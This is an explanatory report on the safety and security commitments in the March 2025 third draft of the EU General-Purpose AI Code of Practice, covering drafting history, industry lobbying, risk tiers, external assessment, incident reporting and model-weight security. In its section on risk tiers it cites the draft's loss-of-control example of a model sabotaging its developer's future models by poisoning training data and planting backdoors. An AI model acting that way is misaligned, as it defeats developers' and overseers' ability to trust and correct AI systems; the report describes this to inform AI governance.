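# The Safety and Security section in the third draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (March 2025)

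## The Code of Practice and its first two drafts

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that offer large AI models in the European Union. Companies that sign it ("signatories") can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts between October 2024 and July 2025. In the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, they put the duties for the most advanced models into a separate Safety and Security section and cut the commitments there from 19 to 16. They made many of those changes in response to the first two drafts and to comments on them from companies and campaigners.

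### The law behind the Code

The AI Act has its own chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. Article 51 singles out a smaller class of these models, those "with systemic risk", for heavier duties. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. According to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train a model. That is a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission uses as its marker for a general-purpose model. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

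The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties on top of the documentation and copyright duties that other providers have. They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
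- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure under an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection.

Article 55 sets out these obligations in half a page and does not specify how often a company must repeat its risk assessment, who should do the testing, or how much security is adequate. The definition of systemic risk is also broad, covering harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". The Act leaves it to a code of practice to turn these phrases into steps that a company can carry out and a regulator can check.

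### What a signature proves

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the writing of such codes. They should cover at least the duties just listed, in proportion to the risks, and contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". The deadline was 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. (Special rules cover models that were already on the market by then, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes.)

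Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law presumes that it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. A code carries no such presumption. The preamble to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, like those of the drafts before and after it, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". The draft also states that providers must still deal with systemic risks for which the Code has no commitment.

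The benefits of signing are mostly practical, because a signatory knows in advance which criteria the AI Office will use. A company that does not sign has to come up with "alternative adequate means" of compliance and submit them to the Commission for assessment.

Companies could threaten not to sign the Code, and the Commission could threaten to write binding common rules if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged the finished one inadequate. During the drafting, the AI Office shared the task of assessing the Code with the AI Board, where the 27 member states sit, and the Commission could also approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since moved the assessment to the Commission and removed the approval power.

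### Who wrote it

The AI Office picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, and with an eye to gender and geographic balance. It gave them organisational support and legal advice. They led four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern general-purpose models at large. The other three wrote the part on systemic risk:

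| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2: Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3: Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4: Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament, and Samwald is an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna.

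The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) puts the number of participants at around 1,000, including member-state representatives and observers. An opening consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 submissions. The first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336, according to the chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

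Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that industry made up roughly 20 percent of participants in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written in early 2025. She thought the imbalance was dangerous because a code drafted "against" industry would, in her view, have no legitimacy. The 20 percent figure understates the companies' access, however, because the chairs also held separate workshops for model providers, a channel that other participants did not have.

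### From the first draft to the second

The chairs started work in October 2024, and the first draft came out on 14 November. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was, in the chairs' words, "light in detail" and included open questions for participants to answer. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November, and the full plenary met on 22 November. Written comments were due by 28 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

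The second draft appeared three weeks later, on 19 December. In between, the chairs had to read 354 submissions, attend a meeting of the AI Board and brief a working group of the European Parliament. They acknowledged that the short timetable had limited their revisions. They had concentrated on clarifications, missing details and proportionality, and they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. They expected that "significant updates" would probably follow in the third draft. This matters when comparing the second draft with the third, because some of the text that disappeared in March 2025 had only been provisional.

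Even so, the second draft was a much heavier document. Caroli found it twice as long as the first. It had three layers:

- A *commitment* is a high-level promise, such as the promise to report serious incidents.
- A *measure* is a detailed step that carries out the commitment.
- A *key performance indicator* (KPI) is meant to show whether the company has met the measure.

The chairs sketched an if-then rule for how the layers might work together. If a company finds that its model has capability X, it puts mitigations Y in place and tracks them with KPIs Z. For the most serious risks, they considered attaching several KPIs to a single measure, so that a company would have to either act on the risk or show robustly that it was extremely unlikely to occur. The KPIs were the least finished layer. Caroli wrote that each measure had its KPIs, but the chairs described them as preliminary examples,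 some quantitative and some qualitative, and attributed the gaps to lack of time. They still expected the final Code to contain more detailed KPIs, but removed KPIs altogether in the third draft.

(The word "measure" is a trap for anyone reading the drafts side by side. In the first draft it names the top layer, with "sub-measures" below it. In the second the top layer became "commitments" and the measures moved down one.)

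Commitments 1 and 2 dealt with documentation and copyright. The other 19, numbers 3 to 21, were for providers of models with systemic risk only:

| Part of the second draft | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Overall duties | 3 Taxonomy of systemic risks; 4 Safety and Security Framework; 5 Safety and Security Model Reports; 6 Risk assessment and mitigation along the model lifecycle |
| Risk assessment | 7 Risk identification; 8 Risk analysis; 9 Risk evaluation; 10 Evidence collection |
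| Technical mitigation | 11 Safety mitigations; 12 Security mitigations; 13 Development and deployment decisions |
| Governance | 14 Responsibility for systemic risk; 15 Framework adherence and adequacy assessment; 16 External risk assessment; 17 Serious incident reporting; 18 Whistleblowing protections; 19 Notifications; 20 Documentation; 21 Public transparency |

The Framework is a company's standing account of how it assesses and limits systemic risks and decides which of them it can accept. A Model Report gives one model's risk results and the company's reasons for releasing it. The first draft had 17 top-level items on the same subjects. The chairs increased the number to 19 by splitting safety mitigations from security mitigations and making risk evaluation a separate commitment.

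All of this rested on the chairs' stated assumption that only a small number of companies would ever have models in this class. If that proved wrong, the chairs might have to change the Code significantly, for instance by grading the commitments so that the riskiest models had the heaviest ones.

### The pressure on the chairs

Caroli judged the second draft both softer on industry and more prescriptive than the first, which is a fair reading. It was softer in that "signatories will" had become "signatories commit to", and reporting an incident no longer implied an admission of wrongdoing. The chairs had also added a decision tree that limited the use of external assessors before release to residual cases, and they stated that such an assessment did not amount to pre-approval. The draft was more prescriptive in that a company would have to review its Framework every six months, where the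 first draft had said annually and the Act gives no interval. For the most severe risks, a company's safety testers would also have to put about as much effort into drawing out a model's full capabilities as its leading non-safety research projects did.

Companies mostly noticed the prescriptive side. CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), a press release from a trade association of technology companies, came out on the same day as the draft. CCIA Europe objected to the pace, counting ten days to comment on the first draft (which is right for working days). It also said that the draft revived two ideas EU lawmakers had already rejected, mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. The complaint about developer size is weak, because Article 56 itself says that KPIs and reporting commitments "shall reflect differences in size and capacity" among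 participants. The complaint about third-party assessment is stronger. Article 55 requires evaluation without saying who should perform it, so any duty to bring in outsiders adds to the text, though "mandatory" is a strong word for a duty that the chairs had just confined to residual cases. According to Caroli, groups focused on long-term AI risk thought external assessment should be compulsory, and so did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

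In early January eight digital-industry lobbies sent the Commission a joint statement along similar lines. On 4 February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said at an event in Brussels that the Code was "unworkable and infeasible" and that Meta opposed signing it (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). Also in February, Google's Kent Walker called the Code a "step in the wrong direction" (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*).

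The public remarks are short on detail. For that, the better sources are two papers in the German parliament's lobby register. One is an unsigned two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. The register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), identifies the filer as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Microsoft granted that the draft had "some welcome improvements" and then went through the systemic-risk commitments one by one:

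- It opposed committing a set percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, which could lock in current methods when automated tools might do the job better.
- It wanted the detailed rules for protecting stored model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) replaced with outcome-based ones that lean on existing security standards.
- It asked the chairs to delete the six-monthly reports on the Framework, in favour of updates when a model's risk profile shifts in a major way.
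- It argued that giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access, on request, along with time, engineering support and computing budgets, went far beyond current norms. Bug bounties and outside research after release should count as well.

Google Germany GmbH filed the other paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which went to the finance ministry on 17 February, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google used harsher language than Microsoft, calling the rules "possibly dangerous", and gave less support for its case, but the two overlapped on outside assessment and six-monthly reports. Google also criticised the KPIs, which it said "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real model safety. Article 56 provides for KPIs, so Google was objecting more to the indicators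 the chairs had chosen than to their right to choose any. Google asked for KPIs tied to the objectives of safety and transparency, without instructions on how to reach them.

Both papers reached a German ministry weeks after the period for written feedback had closed. Germany has a seat on the AI Board, so the ministry was a sensible place to take a complaint that the chairs might not accept.

Others told the chairs the opposite. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, complained that the second draft relied too much on goodwill. It counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" and wanted firm requirements in their place, along with public risk assessments and independent evaluation. Brando Benifei, who co-chaired the European Parliament's working group on the subject, told colleagues on 17 February of "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, as reported in Agence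 Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

### A late third draft

Written feedback on the second draft closed on 15 January 2025, in the same week as the working-group meetings. Workshops with model providers and with member states were planned for the last two weeks of January, and the third draft was planned for the week of 17 February, about a month after feedback closed.

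On 21 February, the Commission postponed the third draft on its website to the end of the month or early March, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025). The Commission published the draft on 11 March, about three weeks late. The 2 May deadline had not changed, so the chairs had just over seven weeks for the last round. They gave participants until 30 March to comment.

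## How the March 2025 draft was restructured, and why

The chairs say in the opening statement of the European Commission's third draft that they concentrated on streamlining, simplifying and clarifying the Code and adding essential details. After most provisions they added a note headed "Summary of changes from the second draft", in which they usually give a reason for each change. These notes are the best record of the chairs' thinking in March 2025, though the chairs often credit a change to "stakeholders" without naming them.

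### From 19 commitments to 16

| Third draft (March 2025) | Second draft (December 2024) |
|---|---|
| II.1 Safety and Security Framework | 4 |
| II.2 Risk assessment and mitigation along the model lifecycle | 6 |
| II.3 Risk identification | 7 |
| II.4 Risk analysis | 8 Risk analysis and 10 Evidence collection |
| II.5 Risk acceptance determination | 9 Risk evaluation and 13 Development and deployment decisions |
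| II.6 Safety mitigations | 11 |
| II.7 Security mitigations | 12 |
| II.8 Safety and Security Model Reports | 5 |
| II.9 Adequacy assessments | 15 Framework adherence and adequacy assessment |
| II.10 Responsibility for systemic risk | 14 |
| II.11 Independent external assessors | 16 External risk assessment |
| II.12 Serious incident reporting | 17 |
| II.13 Non-retaliation protections | 18 Whistleblowing protections |
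| II.14 Notifications | 19 |
| II.15 Documentation | 20 |
| II.16 Public transparency | 21 |
| Appendix 1 (not a commitment) | 3 Taxonomy of systemic risks |

The third draft keeps all 19 subjects in some form. The taxonomy of systemic risks and their sources moved to an appendix. In the second draft, the AI Office had already suggested that parts of the taxonomy might belong in official guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. Evidence collection, which covered model testing and monitoring after release, became part of risk analysis. The chairs also combined decisions on developing and releasing a model with the judgement on whether its risk is acceptable, since a company needs that judgement before it can decide.

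The drop from 19 to 16 is a poor guide to how much work the Code involves. The new section has 62 numbered measures, while the matching part of the second draft had 52, or 56 with the four parts of the taxonomy. (Some of the increase is only layout. Incident reporting, for example, had no numbered measures before.)

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offers the draft as four downloadable documents. One lists all the commitments, and the other three cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security document opens with recitals, statements of principle that guide how to read the rest. The 16 commitments follow, with their measures and references to the AI Act articles they are based on. The document ends with a glossary of 33 terms, Appendix 1 with the taxonomy, and Appendix 2 with advice to the AI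 Office on updating the Code.

### Why the chairs cut

The draft was restructured partly to reduce overlap. The second draft's commitment on the model lifecycle repeated duties found elsewhere, so the chairs moved its parts to the measures on evaluation teams, Model Reports and security. They dropped one duty, monitoring models after retirement, because it seemed hard to do for models whose weights anyone can download and not the best use of resources.

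Many stakeholders, "in particular providers", had also told the chairs that the regular assessments of the Framework would create "too much paperwork without commensurate gain" in safety. The chairs largely accepted this.

The chairs also appealed to proportionality, by which they meant that a measure must suit its purpose, be necessary for it, and not impose an excessive burden. Under the third draft, for instance, a company can stop at a simple test if the test is rigorous and conclusively rules out a given level of risk. The chairs wanted companies to spend their effort on "what really counts".

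The chairs removed all of the second draft's nearly 50 key performance indicators (KPIs) for models with systemic risk. In six of their notes they call KPIs "vulnerable to specification gaming", a term from AI research for meeting the literal terms of a target while missing its purpose. One KPI required 80 percent of the evaluations that a Model Report used for the highest risk tier to be state of the art. A company could have raised its score by leaving weaker tests out of the report, which would have given the AI Office less information. Another KPI required large companies to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, and a company could have met it by relabelling work it was already doing.

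The chairs also objected to particular KPIs. They wrote that counting the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's capabilities did not suit the size and structure of many providers, and would not have been sufficient anyway. They said KPIs on sharing evaluation tools "might have created perverse incentives", an objection Google had also raised. Some companies had read the KPIs on internal responsibilities as compulsory, which the chairs said they had never intended.

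The argument that companies can game KPIs is convincing for percentages and head counts. It is much weaker for deadlines, such as the KPI that gave companies 30 days to give outside researchers access to a released model, because a company either meets a deadline or misses it. The chairs said that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told stakeholders not to expect KPIs in the final Code. The AI Office would therefore have to judge a company's reasoning where it might have checked a number.

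### Four risks that every provider must assess

Appendix 1.1 lists four types of systemic risk that every signatory must assess for every model in this class. The list shrank with each draft, as a comparison with the European Commission's first draft shows:

| First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Same | Same |
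| Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research and development | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | Only "for potential consideration" |

The main list of risks shrank from six to five when two were merged, then to four when discrimination was demoted to Appendix 1.2, a list of other risks "for potential consideration". The appendix also lists risks to public health, critical infrastructure, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material.

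The third draft kept manipulation on the main list but narrowed it. The first two drafts gave election interference as an example. The third focuses on changing particular people's decisions, especially over a long conversation, in ways that cause significant, large-scale harm. Harm to democratic processes as such is now in Appendix 1.2.

The chairs said they wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which is how the AI Act defines systemic risk. They also considered some of the dropped risks serious but better handled by other laws, such as the EU's data protection and digital services rules, or by the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems. The Act's definition gives some support for dropping discrimination. The second draft had described it as a risk from a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies, and a weak model can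 discriminate as easily as a strong one. But the definition also covers fundamental rights, so the Act does not rule out discrimination as a systemic risk where it stems from advanced capabilities.

Appendix 1.2 is also less optional than the phrase "potential consideration" suggests. Under Measure II.3.1, a company must assess any other systemic risk that is specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and that it can reasonably foresee the model posing. It must also describe in the Model Report how it looked for such risks. The second draft was inconsistent about the additional risks, which companies "commit to considering" in one place and "are invited to draw from" in another. The duty therefore did not get much weaker in March 2025 for most of these risks.

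### Reviews without a calendar

The first two drafts had companies reassess a released model at least every six months. Under the second draft's key performance indicators, the target was to repeat all the relevant evaluations for the highest risk tier and half of them for lower tiers. The third draft has no fixed cycle, and the chairs said they aimed to avoid "unnecessary work".

In its place, a company must update its Model Report when it has "reason to believe" that a material change has undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. The draft's examples include a significant change in the model's capabilities, much better evaluation methods, a serious incident, and use of the model in ways the company had not foreseen. The company must keep watching for such changes and send the AI Office any updated report within five business days.

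This is close to what Microsoft had asked for in February. It makes sense for a stable model, where a repeat every six months might find nothing. But unlike a fixed date, it relies on the company to notice problems and judge whether a change is material, so a company that looks less carefully will find fewer reasons to update.

The chairs also changed what Model Reports must contain. A report must now specify how the company intends the model to behave, such as which principles it should follow or which requests it should refuse. It must compare the risk with and without mitigations only "as appropriate", because companies cannot always remove a safeguard for a test, for example when the safeguard was built in early in training.

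The assessments of the Framework changed more. The second draft's six-monthly assessments had two parts: whether the Framework was adequate, and whether the company had adhered to it. The chairs removed the adherence assessment. A company now examines its adherence when it updates a Model Report, so if nothing triggers an update, it has no set date for doing so. They split the adequacy assessment in two:

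- The *model-specific assessment* is due within four weeks of the company notifying the AI Office that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. It describes the planned model, the forecasts of its capabilities, the results so far and any risks during development. One example of such a risk is AI that makes the company's own researchers five times as productive.
- The *Framework assessment* is due every 12 months, or sooner if the company learns of a material change that could significantly undermine the Framework. It looks 12 months ahead, where the second draft looked nine months ahead, because some mitigations can take up to a year to put in place.

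The model-specific assessment goes to the AI Office and can inform it about a new model long before the Model Report, which is due only at release. If significant risks arise during development, the company may also have to update the assessment at later milestones, unless it has completed one in the previous 12 weeks.

### Publication and whistleblowers

The second draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents, with redactions where needed. The third requires them to publish such information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The chairs made the change "to better align with the AI Act". They did not claim that publication was a heavy burden, and noted that it was already common practice in the industry. Their legal point is sound, because Article 55 of the Act does not require publication.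 But the third draft does not say who decides when publication is necessary, so in practice the company would decide first.

The third draft cut most of the whistleblower clause. The second draft had summarised the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive, including confidential reporting channels and a reply within three months, and added six KPIs. Some stakeholders warned that a summary might depart from the directive and create legal uncertainty, so the chairs moved it to a possible recital. In its place they wrote what they called a "modest" commitment that companies will not retaliate against a worker who gives the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. Companies will also tell workers once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

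Workers at larger companies lose little protection under the third draft, because the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements whatever the Code says. Workers at companies with fewer than 50 employees gain some protection, since the directive does not cover those companies and the second draft only "encouraged" the companies to act. But the new clause does not protect a worker who raises a concern only with a manager, and the third draft drops the KPI on anonymous internal reporting.

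### When outsiders must assess a model

Under the second draft, a company had to bring in outsiders before release only for a risk where it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself. Measure II.11.1 of the European Commission's third draft starts from the opposite end. Outsiders must assess every systemic risk that the company has identified, unless the model as a whole is exempt. It works like this:

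1. *Check the date.* The duty applies from 2 November 2025, three months after the AI Act's own duties begin. The chairs added this grace period because stakeholders kept telling them that there were not yet enough capable assessors.
2. *Check whether the model is a "safely derived model".* This is a model made directly from another one, for example by fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or by compressing it. The original must be on the market, have passed through the Code's risk process and have no known material safety or security flaws. The company must also know it well. The new model must score no higher on tests of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must not have made changes likely to add risky capabilities or weaken safeguards, and must foresee no new ways for the model to cause harm.
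3. *Check whether the model is "similarly safe" or safer.* Here the company compares it with any other model with systemic risk that is on the market, has no known material flaws and is sufficiently transparent to the company. The new model must score no higher on tests of the relevant capabilities and risks, and must have no additional abilities or types of input and output.
4. *If neither exemption applies, look for assessors.* The company must use its best efforts, for instance by starting early and running a public call for at least two weeks. Assessors need either recognition from the AI Office or suitable expertise and information security. A company can turn down anyone who will not agree to protect its trade secrets.
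5. *If the search fails, count that against the model.* The company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the failed search in the Model Report. It can still release the model.

Suppose a company releases Model A in January 2026 after the full process, then fine-tunes it in April to draft contracts. The new version scores the same as Model A on general tests, still refuses the same dangerous requests, and creates no new way to cause harm. It is safely derived, so the company needs no outside assessors and no model-specific adequacy assessment. The company can reuse Model A's test results, but it must still write a Model Report showing that the new version meets the criteria. If the company had fine-tuned Model A to find software vulnerabilities, the exemption would not apply, even if the general scores stayed the same.

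In September the company finishes Model B, which it trained from scratch. Model B is better at hacking than anything on the market and can operate a computer by itself. It is neither derived from Model A nor similarly safe, so outsiders must assess all the risks that the company has identified, including the four on the main list. If the company finds qualified assessors for three of the four but none for manipulation, it has to assess manipulation with its own staff, treat the result as less certain, and explain the lack of an outside assessor to the AI Office. It may then release Model B if it still judges the risk acceptable.

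The chairs worried that too broad a definition of safely derived models could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. Their definition is fairly tight, because it excludes new versions that are noticeably more capable than the original. The "similarly safe" exemption is looser in one respect. A model that was on the market before 2 May 2025 can serve as the comparison even if it never went through the Code's risk process, whereas the original of a safely derived model must have done so. In both cases the company applies the criteria itself, and the AI Office sees the reasoning only in the Model Report, by the time of release.

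The third draft also requires companies to support outside research after release by giving researchers access through an API (the interface that software developers use), with free credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks. This replaces the "non-restrictive" access that Microsoft had opposed. The access must include model versions without certain safeguards, for which companies may set stricter entry criteria.

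### What the chairs added or tightened

Several provisions became more demanding:

- For each risk, a company must write at least one *risk scenario*, which sets out how the model could lead to the harm. The chairs added this step to connect identifying a risk with analysing it.
- Evaluation teams need several members with relevant expertise. A person can qualify through a relevant PhD or similar research record, by having designed a published or widely used evaluation, or with three years of applied experience. The chairs suggest that 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations. Stakeholders had complained that the second draft was vague about expertise, access and time.
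- Evaluation results that go to the AI Office must be as rigorous as a paper accepted at a major machine learning conference or in a leading journal. The second draft had set this as an aim, and only for key results on the most severe risks.
- Companies must pay the outside experts and members of the public who help with evaluations appropriately.
- After release, companies can make outside researchers wait at most 30 days before publishing their findings, unless publication would significantly increase systemic risk. A KPI in the second draft had allowed 60.

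Incident reporting changed most. The second draft had repeated the AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" and told companies to focus on incidents that were easier to identify. Stakeholders objected to that focus and wanted clearer deadlines, so the chairs adapted the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The third draft gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity incident or the theft of model weights, ten days for grave physical harm to a person, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. They must keep their records for 36 months instead of 12, because stakeholders found 12 too short.

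### Keeping the Code up to date

The first two drafts had no section on how to revise the Code. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's third draft recommends a full review every two years, with AI Office guidance covering developments in between. The chairs also saw a need for emergency updates to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm. The AI Office would review these updates after they were adopted. The chairs had not worked out who would issue them or how, and asked for suggestions. The preamble lets companies decide whether to sign updates, so even an urgent change might not bind all of them.

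## What changed in the safety and security mitigations

In both drafts, the protection a model needs depends on how the company rates its risks. The company writes its own criteria into its Framework, measures the model against them, and then decides whether to add safeguards, hold the model back or go ahead. In March 2025 the chairs changed the criteria, the decision and the safeguards.

### Risk tiers

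Measure II.1.2 of the European Commission's third draft requires a company to set "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks that every company must assess, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability or harm. The company must explain how each tier relates to a harmful outcome, and must treat at least one tier per risk as unacceptable, particularly without safeguards.

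Some tiers mark a point that a model should never reach. The draft's example for loss of control is a model that sabotages the company's future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors in the code that runs them. Other tiers mark a point that a model may reach only once certain safeguards are in place. For every tier, the company must describe its safeguards and how they might fail, and include a safety margin.

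The second draft required tiers for every systemic risk a company identified. In the third draft, the chairs made them optional outside the four main risks because stakeholders said they might not suit the others. This is reasonable, since levels of hacking ability are easier to describe than levels of damage to democratic processes. A company still needs acceptance criteria for the other risks. The third draft also adds a rule that tiers must be measurable.

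The chairs also dropped a line asking companies to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They said it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. The two did conflict, since one company might define its top cyber tier by what the model can do and another by expected losses in euros, with no way to convert between them. But the chairs could instead have narrowed that freedom. Without a common scale, the AI Office will struggle to tell whether one company's limit is more lenient than a competitor's. It has to rely on each company's justification and on the companies' duty to follow best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, or the AI Office's own guidance where it exists.

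### Forecasting

A company needs to know roughly when a model will reach a tier, because some safeguards take years to build. Under the second draft, a company would give a best-effort timeline for every tier it had not yet reached. The third draft limits this to tiers that depend on specific capabilities, because stakeholders had pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. Companies may also use joint forecasts through industry groups.

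The third draft requires companies to explain their forecasts more fully. A company must state the assumptions behind each forecast, justify the forecast, give figures where possible (such as a range of dates) and later check it, for instance against historical trends. For the four main risks, it must also use its best efforts to find numerical indicators that give early warning of the next risk tier.

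### Deciding whether to proceed

The third draft sets stricter requirements during training. Under the second draft, a company whose model was approaching a high tier had to collect more evidence. Under Measure II.2.2 of the third draft, the company sets milestones in advance, for example every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). At each milestone, it must ask whether the model could foreseeably reach a tier that lacks adequate safeguards before the next milestone. If so, it must have the safeguards ready before the model reaches that tier.

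Under Commitment II.5, the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level. With an unreleased model, it can add safeguards or keep the model off the market. With a released one, it can restrict access, withdraw or recall the model, or "otherwise address the systemic risks", which gives it broad discretion. It must then repeat the risk analysis and the acceptance decision before going further.

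Commitment 13 of the second draft mostly required companies to describe their decision process in the Framework. A company had to explain "whether and how" it would release a model in stages. The third draft requires it to use its best efforts to release the model in stages where necessary, for instance by giving vetted users access first.

The third draft removed one reason for a company to halt. Under the second draft, a company was also expected to say when it would halt because it had not properly mitigated a risk below the unacceptable level. Under the third, it is only asked to consider whether such a risk needs more mitigation before it proceeds. In both drafts, the company applies its own criteria and needs nobody's authorisation, and it only has to disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have a say.

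### Safety mitigations

Safety mitigations limit what a model does or what people can do with it. Measure II.6.1 gives seven examples:

- filtering and cleaning the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out;
- changing the model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse certain requests;
- restricting access, for example to vetted users;
- offering countermeasures or safety tools to others;
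- giving high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
- building infrastructure for AI agents (models that act on their own), such as reputation systems or tools for monitoring incidents.

The last of the seven techniques is new. All seven are optional, as the first six were in the second draft, but the overall requirement is firmer. The second draft "encouraged" companies to consider the listed techniques, whereas under the third they "shall" implement technical safeguards as necessary to reduce risks to acceptable levels, though they can choose which techniques to use.

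The safeguards must be proportionate and state of the art. The draft adds that they "need not always or necessarily mitigate all systemic risks to the greatest extent". The European Commission's second draft has almost the same sentence, so this is not a new concession to industry. It follows from proportionality, because a filter that blocked every question about toxic chemicals would reduce one risk further but make the model useless to chemistry students. The chairs also removed a line that had encouraged companies to weigh the benefits lost through mitigation.

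The new definition of "state of the art" is a bigger concern. In the second draft, it meant the mitigations that best reflected research, technology and experience. In the third, either relevant industry consensus or AI Office guidance can determine which mitigations qualify. Until the AI Office issues guidance, the companies therefore have a large part in setting the standard they must meet.

The chairs also removed the duty to define corrective measures in advance, after feedback about "the complexity of real world incidents". The second draft required a company's Framework to list steps it might take after a serious incident and explain when it might take them. Under the third draft, a company must take corrective measures when an incident happens but need not plan them beforehand, even though the measure is still called "Serious incident response readiness". Elsewhere, the draft still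 requires the Framework to set out how the company would withdraw a model and fall back on another.

### RAND's five security levels

Security mitigations are meant to stop people from stealing the model. Both drafts borrow their standard from RAND (2024), an American research institute, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with about 30 experts. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from password cracking to bribery, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, OC1 to OC5 ("operational capacity"). It then defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

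| Level | Attackers that it should thwart | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Insider-threat programme, restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
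| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 was a demanding target for the industry. In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though she noted that nobody says this publicly.

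For each level, RAND gives a goal, which is an outcome such as thwarting cybercrime syndicates. It also gives a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that goal.

### From prescribed tools to the SL3 goal

The second draft called for security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", while the third requires companies to meet "the RAND SL3 security goal" or equivalent. The change from "benchmark" to "goal" fits the rest of the commitment, which now offers "illustrative examples" instead of listing measures that a company's security "will include".

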